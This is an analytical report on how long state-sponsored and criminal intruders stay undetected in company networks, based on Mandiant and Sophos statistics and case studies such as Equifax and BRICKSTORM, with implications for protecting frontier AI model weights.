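# How long state-sponsored intruders stay undetected in company networks, and what this implies for frontier AI developers

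## What dwell time measures and how an intrusion is dated

Dwell time is the number of days an intruder spends inside a computer network before anyone notices. Security firms publish figures for it, mainly to gauge how well defenders are doing. It also matters to companies that build artificial intelligence, because what a rival state could learn from a break-in depends largely on how long its intruders can go unnoticed. Newer models will overtake a single stolen one, but a spy who stays in the network can copy those too, and can read the research plans and internal messages that explain how the company made them.

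Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. State-sponsored intruders who broke into one would probably be after a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Almost all the published evidence on dwell time comes from other kinds of organisation, so anyone applying it to an AI developer first needs to know what the figures measure.

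How long an intruder stays undetected depends largely on who the intruder is. An espionage group works for a state and seeks information or lasting access, so it benefits from staying hidden. A ransomware operator is a criminal group that encrypts or steals a victim's data and then demands payment, so it must eventually reveal itself. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes the two as diverging in 2025, with criminals working for immediate impact and espionage groups for "extreme persistence". Kutscher is a vice president at Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates intrusions and helps victims clean up after them. This work is called incident response, and most figures on dwell time come from it.

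### From entry to eviction

The theft of personal records from Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, shows the stages of an intrusion with dates. GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Congress's auditors, reports that Equifax administrators discovered in July 2017 that attackers had got into an online portal for consumer disputes. The attackers had entered on 13 May, according to Harvard's Belfer Center, through a flaw in web software that Equifax had failed to patch. They then found unencrypted usernames and passwords that opened other systems. This gave them a foothold, meaning access that no longer depended on the original way in. They went on to collect data, making at least 9,000 queries to 51 databases over 76 days, according to Dark Reading's *GAO Says Equifax Missed Flaws, Intrusion in Massive Breach* (2018).

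Equifax detected the intrusion on 29 July, during routine checks of its systems. Packet Storm's *US government releases post-mortem report on Equifax hack* attributes the delay to a digital certificate that had expired months earlier. Equifax's device for inspecting network traffic needed that certificate, so the attackers' encrypted traffic passed through unexamined.

Dwell time runs from entry to detection, which in the Equifax case was 77 days by the calendar. Published accounts differ slightly even on this well-documented case. They repeat the figure of 76 days, and the Belfer Center puts discovery on 30 July, which would make it 78. The start date is less certain. In a passage that SecureWorld quotes, GAO reports that unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems for a newly announced flaw on 10 March. A scan does not by itself mean that anyone got in, but if this one led straight to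 an entry, the dwell time was 141 days.

Dwell time doesn't measure what the intruder did during the stay. At Equifax, intruders took data on approximately 145 million people in 77 days. SecurityWeek's *Attacker Dwell Times Down, But No Consistent Correlation to Breach Impact* warns against assuming that a shorter stay means less damage. The warning is quite relevant to model weights, because an intruder has to copy them only once.

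Dwell time also excludes anything that happens after detection. Eviction, which means removing the intruder and closing every route back in, can fail. In September 2025 the security firm Volexity found a China-linked group, which it calls VerdantBamboo, on a victim's file-storage system. The group had installed BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a program that gives an intruder hidden remote access). The Hacker News (2026) reports that the first compromise had happened at least 18 months earlier, and that the group returned after the first clean-up. It used stolen administrator credentials to reach the firewall, and from there it planted more malware on another storage device. Investigators later found a version of BRICKSTORM in the firewall of the outside company that managed the victim's IT, and they believe the group had originally entered that way.

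The dwell time in that case is at least 18 months, which does not include the group's second stay. Intruders also prepare for eviction while it is under way. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a copy of the backdoor that intruders installed at another victim after the investigation began, with a timer that kept it silent until a date months ahead. A group may also hold several footholds at once, as in the intrusion of about three years that the response firm Sygnia describes in *China-Nexus Threat Group ‘Velvet Ant’ Abuses F5 Load Balancers for Persistence*. Dwell time can therefore understate how long a spy could watch a company, because it leaves out any access that survives the first clean-up.

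Dwell time ends when someone detects the intrusion. Detection is internal if the victim's own staff or tools find the evidence, and external if an outsider, such as the police or a security firm, warns the victim. The third category is adversary notification, in which the attacker reveals the intrusion, typically with a ransom note. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), victims in the firm's 2025 investigations found the evidence themselves in 52% of cases, outsiders told them in 34% and attackers told them in 14%. Espionage groups have no reason to send a ransom note, so their victims have to rely on internal detection or a warning from an outsider.

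### Reconstructing the first day

Investigators usually know the date an intrusion was detected, but they often have to estimate when the intruder got in. They start with the first suspicious activity anyone noticed, identify the account or machine involved, and look for the earlier login that gave the intruder control of it. They then look for the login before that, and continue until they run out of evidence.

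Investigators date an intrusion mainly from logs, the automatic records that computers keep of logins, connections and commands. Yoder and colleagues reproduce entries from a server that manages virtual machines, which are complete computers running as software on shared hardware. At 03:37 on 1 April 2025, an intruder used an administrator account there to order a copy of a domain controller, the server that holds an organisation's passwords. The copy was ready at 03:42, and by 04:06 the intruder had deleted it. The entries are timed to the second, so an investigator can still date these actions precisely months later. Windows servers also keep a User Access Log of attempted connections, which often reaches much further back than the ordinary event log, and Yoder and colleagues advise investigators to collect it.

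Combining logs from many machines works only if their clocks agree. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, written with agencies from the United States, Britain and several other countries, recommends that all systems use a single trustworthy time source and one date format. Without these, an investigator may put two events in the wrong order and mistake a later step for the initial break-in.

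File timestamps are a second source of evidence. An operating system records when each file was created or last changed, so the date on a backdoor suggests when the intruder installed it. Some intruders alter these dates, a practice called timestomping, which can make a backdoor look older or newer than it is. Careful investigators therefore check the dates against a log from another machine.

Old backups can still be used to date an intrusion after the intruder has deleted the malware. In several of the BRICKSTORM cases, the intruders had already removed the backdoor from the machines they had used, and Mandiant found it in backup images, which are stored copies of a machine from an earlier date. If a machine's March backup contains the backdoor and its February backup does not, the intruder installed it on that machine between the two dates. The same intruder may have been on other machines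 before that.

### Why the start date is usually a lower bound

Mandiant (2024) defines dwell time as the period "from compromise to detection". SecurityWeek, writing about the same firm's statistics, counts from the "assumed" initial intrusion. The qualification is warranted because investigators can measure only from the first surviving evidence of the intruder. If earlier evidence has disappeared, the intruder was there longer than the measured time.

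The usual reason for the loss is log retention, the length of time a company keeps its records. Ninety days is a common standard. Suppose an intruder enters on 1 January 2024 and the victim notices 400 days later, on 4 February 2025. With 90 days of logs, the record begins on 6 November 2024, 310 days after the intruder entered, and shows the intruder already active on its first day. Unless a backup or a file timestamp reaches further back, investigators can establish only that the intruder stayed for at least 90 days.

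Companies often lose logs without deciding to. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that many systems overwrite their oldest entries when storage runs out, and that default retention periods are often too short. It advises organisations to plan for incidents that take up to 18 months to discover. Intruders also wipe logs on the machines they control, so Mandiant recommends immediately sending copies to a central store.

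Some machines record hardly anything. An edge device is an appliance at the border of a network, such as a firewall, a router or a VPN gateway through which staff connect from home. Most of these devices cannot run EDR (endpoint detection and response), the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. Kutscher adds that they have little storage and that their files and memory are hard to examine, so investigators may find few traces even when they know where to look. If an intruder enters through an edge device and later moves to a Windows server, the intrusion may appear to have begun at the server.

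*BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), a report by the American agencies CISA and NSA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, describes a case in which the first precisely dated activity came after the initial compromise. On 11 April 2024, Chinese state-sponsored intruders connected to a victim's web server through a web shell, a small program that takes commands from outside. By the next day they had reached the internal network, and they went on to install the BRICKSTORM backdoor on the server that managed the victim's virtual machines. They kept their access until at least 3 September 2025, or 510 days. This figure measures known access, since it ends with the last known use of the backdoor and not with a detection. It is also a minimum because the web shell was already on the server on 11 April, and the incident data did not reveal when someone had planted it.

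The estimated start date of an intrusion can also change during an investigation. South Korean investigators first dated the earliest malware in a breach of the mobile operator SK Telecom to 15 June 2022 (The Korea Times, 2025). Their final findings dated it to 6 August 2021, about ten months earlier (The Asia Business Daily, *Government*). The regulator that fined the company also put the first infiltration in August 2021 (TelecomTV, *SK Telecom fined, slammed by regulator over data breach*).

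Missing logs also limited what investigators could determine about data theft at SK Telecom. The available firewall logs covered 3 December 2024 to 24 April 2025 and showed no sign of data leaving. Investigators had no such logs for the preceding three years and four months. In The Asia Business Daily's *SKT Hacking Began Three Years Ago*, a senior science ministry official said of that earlier period that "we cannot determine what happened". An AI developer in the same position might learn that an intruder had been present for years and still not know which models had been stolen.

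Dwell time can also be overestimated. A forged timestamp can push the start too far back, and so can a trace left by someone else, because criminal groups sometimes break in and hand their access to another group. Investigators can test a suspicious early trace against other evidence, but they cannot test traces that no longer exist, so it is reasonable to read most long dwell times as minimums. SecurityBrief UK reports one of the longest this way, dating the "earliest forensic artifacts" of the intrusion that Sygnia named Operation Highland to 2016.

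### Median and mean

Published figures usually summarise many intrusions in one number, which can vary greatly depending on whether it is a median or a mean. For five intrusions that lasted 3, 6, 9, 120 and 900 days, the median, or middle value, is 9 days, while the mean, the total divided by five, is about 208 days. The median describes a typical intrusion in this group and would still be 9 days if the longest had lasted twice as long. The mean is longer than four of the five intrusions because the 900-day intrusion accounts for most of the total.

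| Case | Lengths in days | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| True lengths | 3, 6, 9, 120, 900 | 9 | 208 |
| Longest stay doubled | 3, 6, 9, 120, 1,800 | 9 | 388 |
| No evidence older than 90 days survives | 3, 6, 9, 90, 90 | 9 | 40 |

The last row shows the effect of lost logs. If investigators record the two long intrusions as 90 days, the length they can prove, the mean falls from 208 days to 40 and the median stays the same. Short log retention therefore has little effect on the median when most intrusions are found quickly, but it can badly distort a mean, or any figure for espionage alone.

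Mandiant reports a median dwell time of 14 days across all types of intruder in its 2025 investigations worldwide, and a median of 122 days for espionage cases. Since at least half of those espionage cases lasted 122 days or more, investigators must often have had evidence more than 90 days old. Yoder and colleagues report an average of 393 days for BRICKSTORM. If this is the mean, as "average" usually means, a few very long stays may have raised it well above the typical case. But in many of those intrusions the logs did not go back to the initial entry, so the true average is probably higher than 393 days.

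## Mandiant's yearly figures from 2011 to 2025

Mandiant has published a median dwell time for every year since 2011 in its annual report, *M-Trends*. The median fell from 416 days in 2011 to 10 days in 2023, then rose to 14 days in 2025. Each figure covers all the intrusions Mandiant investigated that year, whoever was behind them, so the medians are a poor guide to state-backed intruders. The reports also show how many intruders still go unnoticed for months or years, and who eventually notices them.

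### How Mandiant compiles the figures

The three most recent editions each cover the calendar year before publication. For the 2026 edition, Mandiant counted the cases in which it identified "targeted attack activity" during 2025, a category that includes ransomware and fraud as well as espionage. Mandiant assigns each case to the year of the investigation, so an intruder who entered in 2022 and was discovered in 2025 counts towards 2025, and intruders who have not yet been discovered are not counted.

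Evidence of when an intrusion started is often missing. Mandiant could not establish how the intruder got in for 34% of the intrusions it investigated in 2024, according to its *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025). The firm took this as a sign of possible gaps in companies' logging and detection. In some of those cases, the intruder had probably been in the network longer than the recorded time.

The 2025 investigations took more than 500,000 hours. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) put the 2024 total at more than 450,000. High-tech companies were the largest group of clients in 2025, at 17% of investigations, followed by finance (14.6%), business and professional services (13.3%) and healthcare (11.9%). A frontier AI developer would presumably count as high-tech, but Mandiant gives no dwell times by industry.

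Mandiant does not publish the number of cases or the underlying data, but readers can infer the number with fair confidence because many of the published percentages have one decimal place and only certain totals fit them all. For 2025, a total of 412 cases reproduces the distribution of dwell times exactly, and splitting it into 54 ransomware cases and 358 others reproduces the separate distributions for those two groups. The regional tables imply 292 cases in the Americas, 67 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 51 in Japan and Asia-Pacific, a total of 410. The same method gives 443 cases for 2024, including 92 ransomware cases. All the case numbers below are inferred this way.

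Mandiant's 412 investigations in 2025 took an average of about 1,200 hours each, or more than seven months of full-time work for one person. The statistics therefore cover fairly serious intrusions at organisations that could pay for that much help. SecurityWeek cautioned that the 2023 figures reflect Mandiant's own telemetry and "do not provide globally complete or accurate statistics".

### The global median

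The table gives each year's median for all intrusions, for those that victims found themselves (internal), and for those they learned of from someone else (external). The external column includes intrusions revealed by ransom notes as well as by warnings from outsiders. The last column gives the share of intrusions that victims found themselves.

| Year | Median, all cases (days) | Internal (days) | External (days) | Found internally |
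|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | – | – | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | – | – | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
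| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% |

Mandiant reprints the series in each edition, and the values for 2011 to 2023 in *M-Trends 2024* (2024) match those in the two later editions. ITWeb's *Global median dwell time declines to just over two weeks* (2023) also gives 21 days for 2021 and 16 for 2022, taken from the 2023 edition. In the 2025 edition, Mandiant describes the rise from 10 to 11 days as the first since *M-Trends* began, but that edition's table also shows a rise from 99 days in 2016 to 101 in 2017.

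Mandiant gives no separate medians for internal and external detection before 2015. The 2024 edition combines all external notifications into one median, while the 2025 and 2026 editions also give separate medians for notifications from attackers and from other outsiders. The separation matters for espionage because the combined median partly reflects ransom notes, which spies do not send.

### Who noticed first

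In 2025, victims found evidence of the intrusion themselves in just over half of cases, up from 43% the year before. The share of cases in which an outsider warned them fell by about the same amount.

| Who noticed first | Share, 2024 | Median, 2024 (days) | Share, 2025 | Median, 2025 (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | 43% | 10 | 52% | 9 |
| An outsider | 43% | 26 | 34% | 26 |
| The attacker, by announcing it | 14% | 5 | 14% | 7 |
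| Outsider and attacker combined | 57% | 11 | 48% | 25 |
| All cases | 100% | 11 | 100% | 14 |

The combined external median more than doubled, from 11 to 25 days, which Mandiant calls a significant increase. However, the median for outsiders was 26 days in both years, and the median for attackers rose by only two days, so the increase does not show that outsiders have become slower to warn victims. A combined median can change a lot when few cases lie near it, and that seems to have happened here.

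Changes in extortion may have contributed. Attackers revealed 14% of intrusions in both 2024 and 2025, but the share of those that involved ransomware fell from about seven in ten to about four in ten. In many of the rest, criminals probably copied data, left the victim's systems running and demanded money later. In one large campaign, criminals broke into companies' Oracle business software in August 2025 and sent their extortion emails in September. Victims of such thefts may not hear from the attacker until weeks after the break-in, whereas ransomware victims notified by the attacker in 2025 heard after a median of five days.

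The table also does not explain why the overall median rose. Victims found a larger share of intrusions themselves and found them a day sooner, while outsiders took as long as before but accounted for fewer cases. The overall median rose despite these changes because it depends on how the cases in each category are spread out, which the three category medians do not show.

### Short and long stays

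The distribution of dwell times is a better guide than the median to how often an intruder stays hidden for a long time. The table gives the share of each year's cases in each range. The last column combines Mandiant's two longest categories, one to five years and five years or more.

| Year | A week or less | 8 to 30 days | 31 days to 6 months | 6 months to 1 year | Over 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
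| 2018 | 15.0% | 16.0% | 36.0% | 13.0% | 19.0% |
| 2019 | 22.2% | 18.5% | 29.2% | 9.3% | 20.8% |
| 2020 | 35.3% | 17.2% | 26.7% | 6.6% | 14.2% |
| 2021 | 37.4% | 17.7% | 26.2% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| 2022 | 42.0% | 16.0% | 24.0% | 7.0% | 11.0% |
| 2023 | 43.3% | 22.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| 2024 | 45.1% | 17.6% | 23.9% | 5.9% | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 41.5% | 20.1% | 26.7% | 5.6% | 6.0% |

In 2025, the median case lasted two weeks, but 48 of the 412 cases lasted more than six months. Of these, 25 lasted more than a year, or about one in sixteen of all cases, and one lasted at least five years. The true share lasting over a year is probably somewhat higher because of lost logs. None of the 54 ransomware cases lasted more than a year.

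The share of stays longer than a year fell from about a fifth in 2018 and 2019 to 6% in 2023, and has changed little since. Long stays may not have become rarer, because their share would also have fallen if their number had stayed the same while Mandiant took on many more short cases. The 2018 figures are whole percentages, which are too coarse for working out the number of cases.

### Regional differences

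Regional medians differ by several days, and they did not all move in the same direction in 2025.

| Region of the victim | Inferred cases, 2025 | Median, 2024 (days) | Median, 2025 (days) | Internal, 2025 (days) | External, 2025 (days) | Over 1 year, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 292 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 17 | 5.5% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 67 | 27 | 20 | 19 | 21 | 10.5% |
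| Japan and Asia-Pacific | 51 | 6 | 15 | 7 | 38 | 2.0% |

About seven in ten cases came from the Americas, so the global median mostly reflects that region, which would also include the leading American AI developers. Victims in the Americas found intruders faster than victims in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where the median fell by a week in 2025 but long stays remained more common. Mandiant describes several intrusions there by UNC1549, an Iranian espionage group that kept its access for between several months and more than two years.

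In Japan and Asia-Pacific, the median rose from 6 days to 15. Mandiant attributes this to stealthy intrusions, some by espionage groups and others by criminals who studied a company for months before diverting its payments. The evidence for a trend is weak, because the region had only about 51 cases in 2025 and 43 in 2024, and seven lasted more than six months in each year. Swings of this size are common in the regional figures, and a single campaign against a few companies could cause one.

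### Why the median fell

Mandiant attributes most of the long decline in dwell time to better defence. In the 2024 edition, it infers "meaningful, measurable improvements" in organisations' defensive capabilities from falling dwell times and rising rates of internal discovery. The fall in dwell time supports this, since the median for intrusions that victims found themselves dropped from 56 days in 2015 to 9 in 2023. Ransom notes cannot explain that drop, because a case revealed by a ransom note does not count as internal discovery.

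The share of intrusions that victims discovered themselves is weaker evidence. It rose from 6% in 2011 to a peak of 62% in 2017, then fell to 37% by 2022, while the overall median time to detection kept falling, from 101 days in 2017 to 16 in 2022. Over those five years, victims became faster at finding intruders themselves, and outsiders warned them sooner about the rest. Mandiant suggests that communication between outsiders and victims improved. In cases without ransomware, the median time to detection through an outside warning fell from 27 days in 2022 to 20 in 2023.

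Ransomware is another possible cause, since attackers who announce themselves bring the median down, but its direct effect in recent years is small. In 2023, ransomware made up 23% of cases and had a median of 5 days. Excluding it would have raised that year's overall median from 10 days to 13, still far below the 78 days of 2018.

The other cases also include plenty of crime, so a broader shift from spies to criminals might still have shortened the median. Mandiant's figures on motive are evidence against this for at least part of the period. The share of cases in which investigators saw an attempt to make money fell from 38% in 2020 to 30% in 2021 and 26% in 2022, and the median also fell in 2021 and 2022. But the motive series in recent editions begins in 2020, the year the median fell from 56 days to 24, so it cannot show whether a surge of ransomware caused that drop.

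Mandiant's clientele also changed, and this is the hardest explanation to test. Outsiders had alerted 94% of the victims in 2011 and 63% in 2012, while the median fell from 416 days to 243. Companies are unlikely to have become that much better at detection in a year. More plausibly, Mandiant's new mix of clients included more that had noticed something themselves and called for help early. The median for victims alerted by outsiders was similarly erratic later, falling from 320 days in 2015 to 107 in 2016 and then rising to 186 in 2017.

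The mix of clients still shifts. Government bodies were the largest group in 2022 but tied for fifth place in 2023, which Mandiant suggests may be because there were fewer new investigations related to the war in Ukraine. High-tech companies overtook finance in 2025. Separating the effect of better detection from that of changing clients would require medians for the same kind of victim and the same kind of intruder over many years, which Mandiant does not publish. The decline since 2015 is so large, and appears in so many of the breakdowns, that better detection very likely accounts for a good part of it. The figures before 2015 are much weaker evidence because there are no medians by detection source to check them against.

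### Why it rose after 2023

Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 days to 14 in 2025 largely to long-running espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who obtain remote jobs under false identities to earn money for their government. Both kinds of case went undetected for a median of 122 days in 2025. Espionage groups also doubled from 8% to 16% of all the groups Mandiant encountered, although a single group can account for one case or many.

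The distribution only partly fits this explanation. Stays of 31 days to six months, the range that includes 122 days, grew from 23.9% of cases to 26.7%. But stays of more than six months fell from about 13% of cases to under 12%, and that share should have grown if very long espionage operations had driven the rise.

The share of intrusions detected within a week also fell, from 45.1% to 41.5%. About one of those 3.6 percentage points came from the drop in ransomware from 21% of cases to 13%, and the rest came from slower detection in both ransomware and other cases.

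The whole rise may also be due to chance. If the 2024 and 2025 cases were random samples from an unchanging population, the share of short intrusions would differ by 3.6 percentage points or more nearly 30% of the time. A small number of cases could also shift the median. In 2025, 171 intrusions lasted a week or less, and about 35 more lasted between 8 and 14 days, or roughly five for each day. If about 15 of the longer intrusions had been discovered within 11 days, the median would have been 11 days, the same as in 2024. Fifteen cases are less than 4% of the caseload, and one widespread criminal campaign or one batch of North Korean job fraud could account for that many.

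## Ransomware operators and espionage groups compared

Mandiant's overall median combines two kinds of intrusion that end for different reasons. A ransomware operator normally announces itself once it has encrypted or copied what it wants. If nobody interrupts the operation, its dwell time is how long it took to prepare.

An espionage group never announces itself with a ransom demand, so its dwell time is how long the victim or an outsider takes to detect it.

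A short median dwell time for ransomware is therefore poor evidence that companies are good at detecting intruders. If ransomware operators worked twice as fast, the median would fall even if victims got no better at finding them. A fall in the espionage median would be better evidence of improved detection, although it could also result from a change in which intrusions are discovered.

### Ransomware in Mandiant's cases

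Many ransomware operators do not choose when their intrusion ends. Mandiant reports that in 2025, attackers announced 44% of ransomware intrusions, victims found 41% and outsiders warned the victim in the other 15%. Those shares correspond to 24, 22 and 8 of the year's 54 ransomware cases. The attackers' real share may be somewhat higher, because Mandiant counts suspicious activity reported by staff as internal detection, and this could include an employee who finds encrypted files before anyone has read the ransom note.

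The fullest figures are for 2024, when the median ransomware intrusion lasted six days, one day longer than in 2023.

| Who noticed first | Share of ransomware cases, 2024 | Median, 2024 (days) | Share of ransomware cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker, by announcing it | 49% | 5 | 44% |
| The victim | 30% | 29 | 41% |
| An outsider | 21% | 5 | 15% |
| All ransomware cases | 100% | 6 | 100% |

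In 2025, attackers who announced their intrusions had again gone undetected for a median of five days. In 2024, attackers announced only 5% of intrusions that didn't involve ransomware, and victims and outsiders each found about half of the rest.

Victims found 41% of ransomware intrusions in 2025, up from 30% the year before. This suggests they have become better at interrupting ransomware, but the samples are small. A difference at least this large would appear about one time in five even if nothing had changed.

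Victims who found ransomware intrusions themselves took a median of 29 days, compared with 10 days for intrusions of all kinds in 2024. The ransomware median is probably higher because slow intrusions are overrepresented among those that victims find, not because ransomware operators are unusually hard to detect. An operator who encrypts on the fifth day ends the intrusion before the victim has had much chance to notice it. The 29-day median is also based on only about 28 cases.

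In Mandiant's distribution for 2024, some ransomware intrusions also lasted for months. The case numbers in the table are inferred from the percentages, as in the previous section.

| Dwell time | Ransomware (92 cases) | All other cases (351) |
|---|---|---|
| A week or less | 56.5% | 42.2% |
| 8 to 30 days | 18.5% | 17.4% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 19.6% | 25.1% |
| 6 months to 1 year | 2.2% | 6.8% |
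| Over 1 year | 3.3% | 8.6% |

A quarter of the ransomware cases lasted more than a month, and three lasted more than a year. Mandiant's definition of a ransomware-related intrusion may explain some of these long stays. It covers any intrusion that gave access to a group that aims to encrypt data, even if a different group broke in. The recorded stay can therefore include months when the first group held the access and did little with it.

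The column for other cases includes fraud, cryptocurrency theft and extortion over stolen data, so it can't be used as an estimate for espionage. Over 40% of these intrusions were discovered within a week, and the real gap between ransomware and espionage is much wider than the gap between the two columns.

Dwell time is counted from when attackers enter the network, so it also leaves out the work that criminals do before they get in. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who tried to guess passwords for a victim's VPN on and off for nearly a year before one worked.

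### Hand-offs between criminal groups

Some criminals specialise in breaking in. They infect many computers by low-effort methods, such as malicious advertisements, and pass the access to a second group, which may then deploy ransomware. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports this pattern in 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022. It is more common in ransomware cases, 30% of which began with an earlier compromise in 2025, according to Kutscher, twice the share of the previous year.

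The median time between one group breaking into a network and a second group gaining access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant attributes the fall to a change in how groups hand over access. Groups that break in used to sell their access on underground markets, which took time. Many now work directly with a partner and install the partner's malware during the initial infection.

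The 22 seconds is not a dwell time, and the second group can wait as long as it likes before using its new access. Help Net Security describes a 2025 case in which about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first hands-on activity. That group later destroyed the victim's backups and deployed ransomware.

Faster hand-offs also explain little of the change in dwell time. Eliminating an eight-hour wait shortens an intrusion by a third of a day, and only about one case in eleven involved a hand-off. Faster hand-offs matter more to a company's security staff. In 2022, a team that removed a minor infection within a few hours could often have acted before a more dangerous group received the access. Now the team has to assume that the more dangerous group already has access.

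Espionage groups have less reason to rush the hand-off. Speed helps criminals make money before the victim reacts, but a spy who expects to stay for months gains little from saving eight hours.

### Figures from other response firms

Mandiant's clients are mostly organisations that can pay for a long investigation, so its ransomware figures might not hold for smaller companies. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), the latest yearly report from a firm that sells security software and monitoring, draws on 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees account for 84% of them, and more than half have 250 or fewer.

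About 31% of the cases in Sophos's data are incident-response cases, in which a victim called for help. The other 69% come from customers whose networks Sophos analysts already monitored. The median dwell time was three days overall, five days for the incident-response cases and two days for the monitored customers. Sophos apparently counts from the start of the attack to its detection, much as Mandiant does.

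The difference between five days and two suggests that continuous monitoring shortens intrusions. But companies that pay for monitoring probably differ in other ways too, and monitoring may catch minor intrusions that an unmonitored company would never have reported.

Sophos (2025) reports a median dwell time of four days for ransomware cases in its 2024 incident-response work, and 11.5 days for cases without ransomware. Mandiant's median for ransomware in the same year was six days. The two firms have such different clients that their ransomware figures are unlikely to be this close by accident, so a median of less than a week can reasonably be treated as typical of ransomware in general.

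Comparisons between Sophos' own editions are less reliable. The overall median rose from two days in 2024 to three in the latest edition, while the incident-response median fell from seven days to five. The newer sample includes cases from Secureworks, a response firm that Sophos bought in February 2025, so Secureworks no longer provides an independent check. Sophos has also begun to sell investigations by the hour. This brought in many small cases of hijacked email accounts, which may have shortened the incident-response median.

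Missing logs may make some of these medians too short. Sophos found logs missing in many of its cases, and problems with log retention had doubled in a year. The main cause was firewalls that kept records for only seven days by default, or in some cases 24 hours.

Sophos' timings show that criminals are often close to finishing when someone notices them. Intruders who stole data typically did so about 79 hours after the attack began and less than two hours before detection, so detection usually came too late to prevent the theft. Sophos doesn't separate these times by type of attack. In some cases the theft itself may have raised the alarm, and in others the attackers may have started encrypting soon afterwards.

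Unit 42, the response team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, has publicised a much shorter time of about 72 minutes for attackers to steal data, down from five hours. Digitalisation World's *Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) reports that the figure comes from a sample of more than 750 incidents across 50 countries. AlgeriaTech's *The 72-Minute Number, In Context* points out that it describes the fastest cases, not the median.

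Even a median would not be comparable with dwell time, because Unit 42 measures the time from entry to theft. An intruder who copies files after 72 minutes can remain in the network for another year. The table shows what each firm measures.

| Source | Cases | Start and end of the measured period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Ransomware, 2024 | First evidence of the attacker to detection | Median of 6 days |
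| Sophos | Ransomware, incident response, 2024 | Start of the attack to detection | Median of 4 days |
| Sophos | All types, incident response, 2025 | Start of the attack to detection | Median of 5 days |
| Sophos | All types, monitored customers, 2025 | Start of the attack to detection | Median of 2 days |
| Digitalisation World on Unit 42 | Fastest cases, 2025 | Entry to data theft | About 72 minutes |
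| Mandiant | Cases with a hand-off, 2025 | First group's entry to second group's access | Median of 22 seconds |

None of these figures is much help with espionage. Most of Sophos's cases involve small companies, with manufacturers the largest group. Sophos sorts cases by type of attack and would presumably count a spy's intrusion as a network breach, along with many failed or interrupted crimes.

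### The 122-day median for espionage

Mandiant reports a median dwell time of 122 days for espionage in 2025, roughly 20 times its ransomware median for 2024. Most ransomware operators were not trying to stay for four months, so the ratio does not measure how much better espionage groups are at hiding.

The figure covers only espionage groups that were caught, and it doesn't show how long the longest stays were. Averages for particular campaigns can be far higher, such as 393 days for BRICKSTORM.

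It is also slightly unclear which cases the 122-day median covers. Mandiant reports it for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, and it would be unusual for two separate sets of cases to have the same median. Kutscher writes of "the median dwell time for both categories", which could also describe a single median for the two sets combined. If Mandiant did combine them, the median for espionage alone could be higher or lower.

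The espionage category also depends on Mandiant's judgement of motive. Investigators may recognise espionage more easily when the intruder stayed for a year and left plenty of evidence than when the intruder stayed for a week. If they leave many short espionage cases unclassified, the true median for all the espionage they encounter is below 122 days. Lost logs can bias the reported median the other way, making it too low, because they hide when an intrusion began.

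The 122-day figure is therefore best treated as a rough central value for recognised espionage in one year, but it is still much better evidence about state-backed intruders than the overall median of 14 days.

### Why North Korean IT workers are a poor comparison

The North Korean IT workers in Mandiant's statistics get access by being hired under false identities, not by breaking in. The employer gives them a laptop and an account. Their dwell time presumably starts when they begin work and ends when the employer learns who they are.

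Security software has little to detect in such a case. Mandiant reports that the workers mostly did the jobs they were hired for, and that their activity blended almost entirely into legitimate traffic. Apart from the employment fraud, Mandiant found direct evidence of malicious activity in fewer than five investigations in 2024. A hacker, by comparison, has to find a way in, take over accounts and move between machines, and each step can leave evidence or set off an alert.

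The workers do have to hide where they are. Many connect through commercial VPN services, and some pay people in the employer's country to receive their laptops and keep them running. In a 2023 case, an employer had sent a laptop to an apartment block in a large American city. When law enforcement went there, they found an empty apartment and the laptop's box. The employer had suspected nothing until the authorities contacted it.

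Many of the cases Mandiant investigated in 2024 began similarly, with a warning from an agency such as the FBI. Employers can also notice that a new colleague refuses to appear on camera, or that the delivery address for a laptop doesn't match the person's supposed home. These discoveries depend much more on recruitment checks and police work than on network monitoring, so a company that is very good at catching hackers could still employ one of these workers for a year.

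Help Net Security notes that several workers went undetected for more than a year. Their cases are useful evidence about insiders, a reasonable concern for an AI developer that hires remote engineers, but they help little in estimating how long a hacker would stay undetected in the same company's network. The matching medians should not count as two independent estimates of the same thing.

### How espionage affects the overall median

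Espionage cases last so long that even a modest number of them can make companies seem slower to find other intruders than they are. Suppose 16 of every 100 cases were espionage and all 16 lasted more than 14 days. If the overall median is 14 days, about 50 of the 100 cases lasted 14 days or less, and all 50 would be among the 84 other cases. Since 50 is about 60% of 84, 14 days would be roughly the 60th percentile of the other cases.

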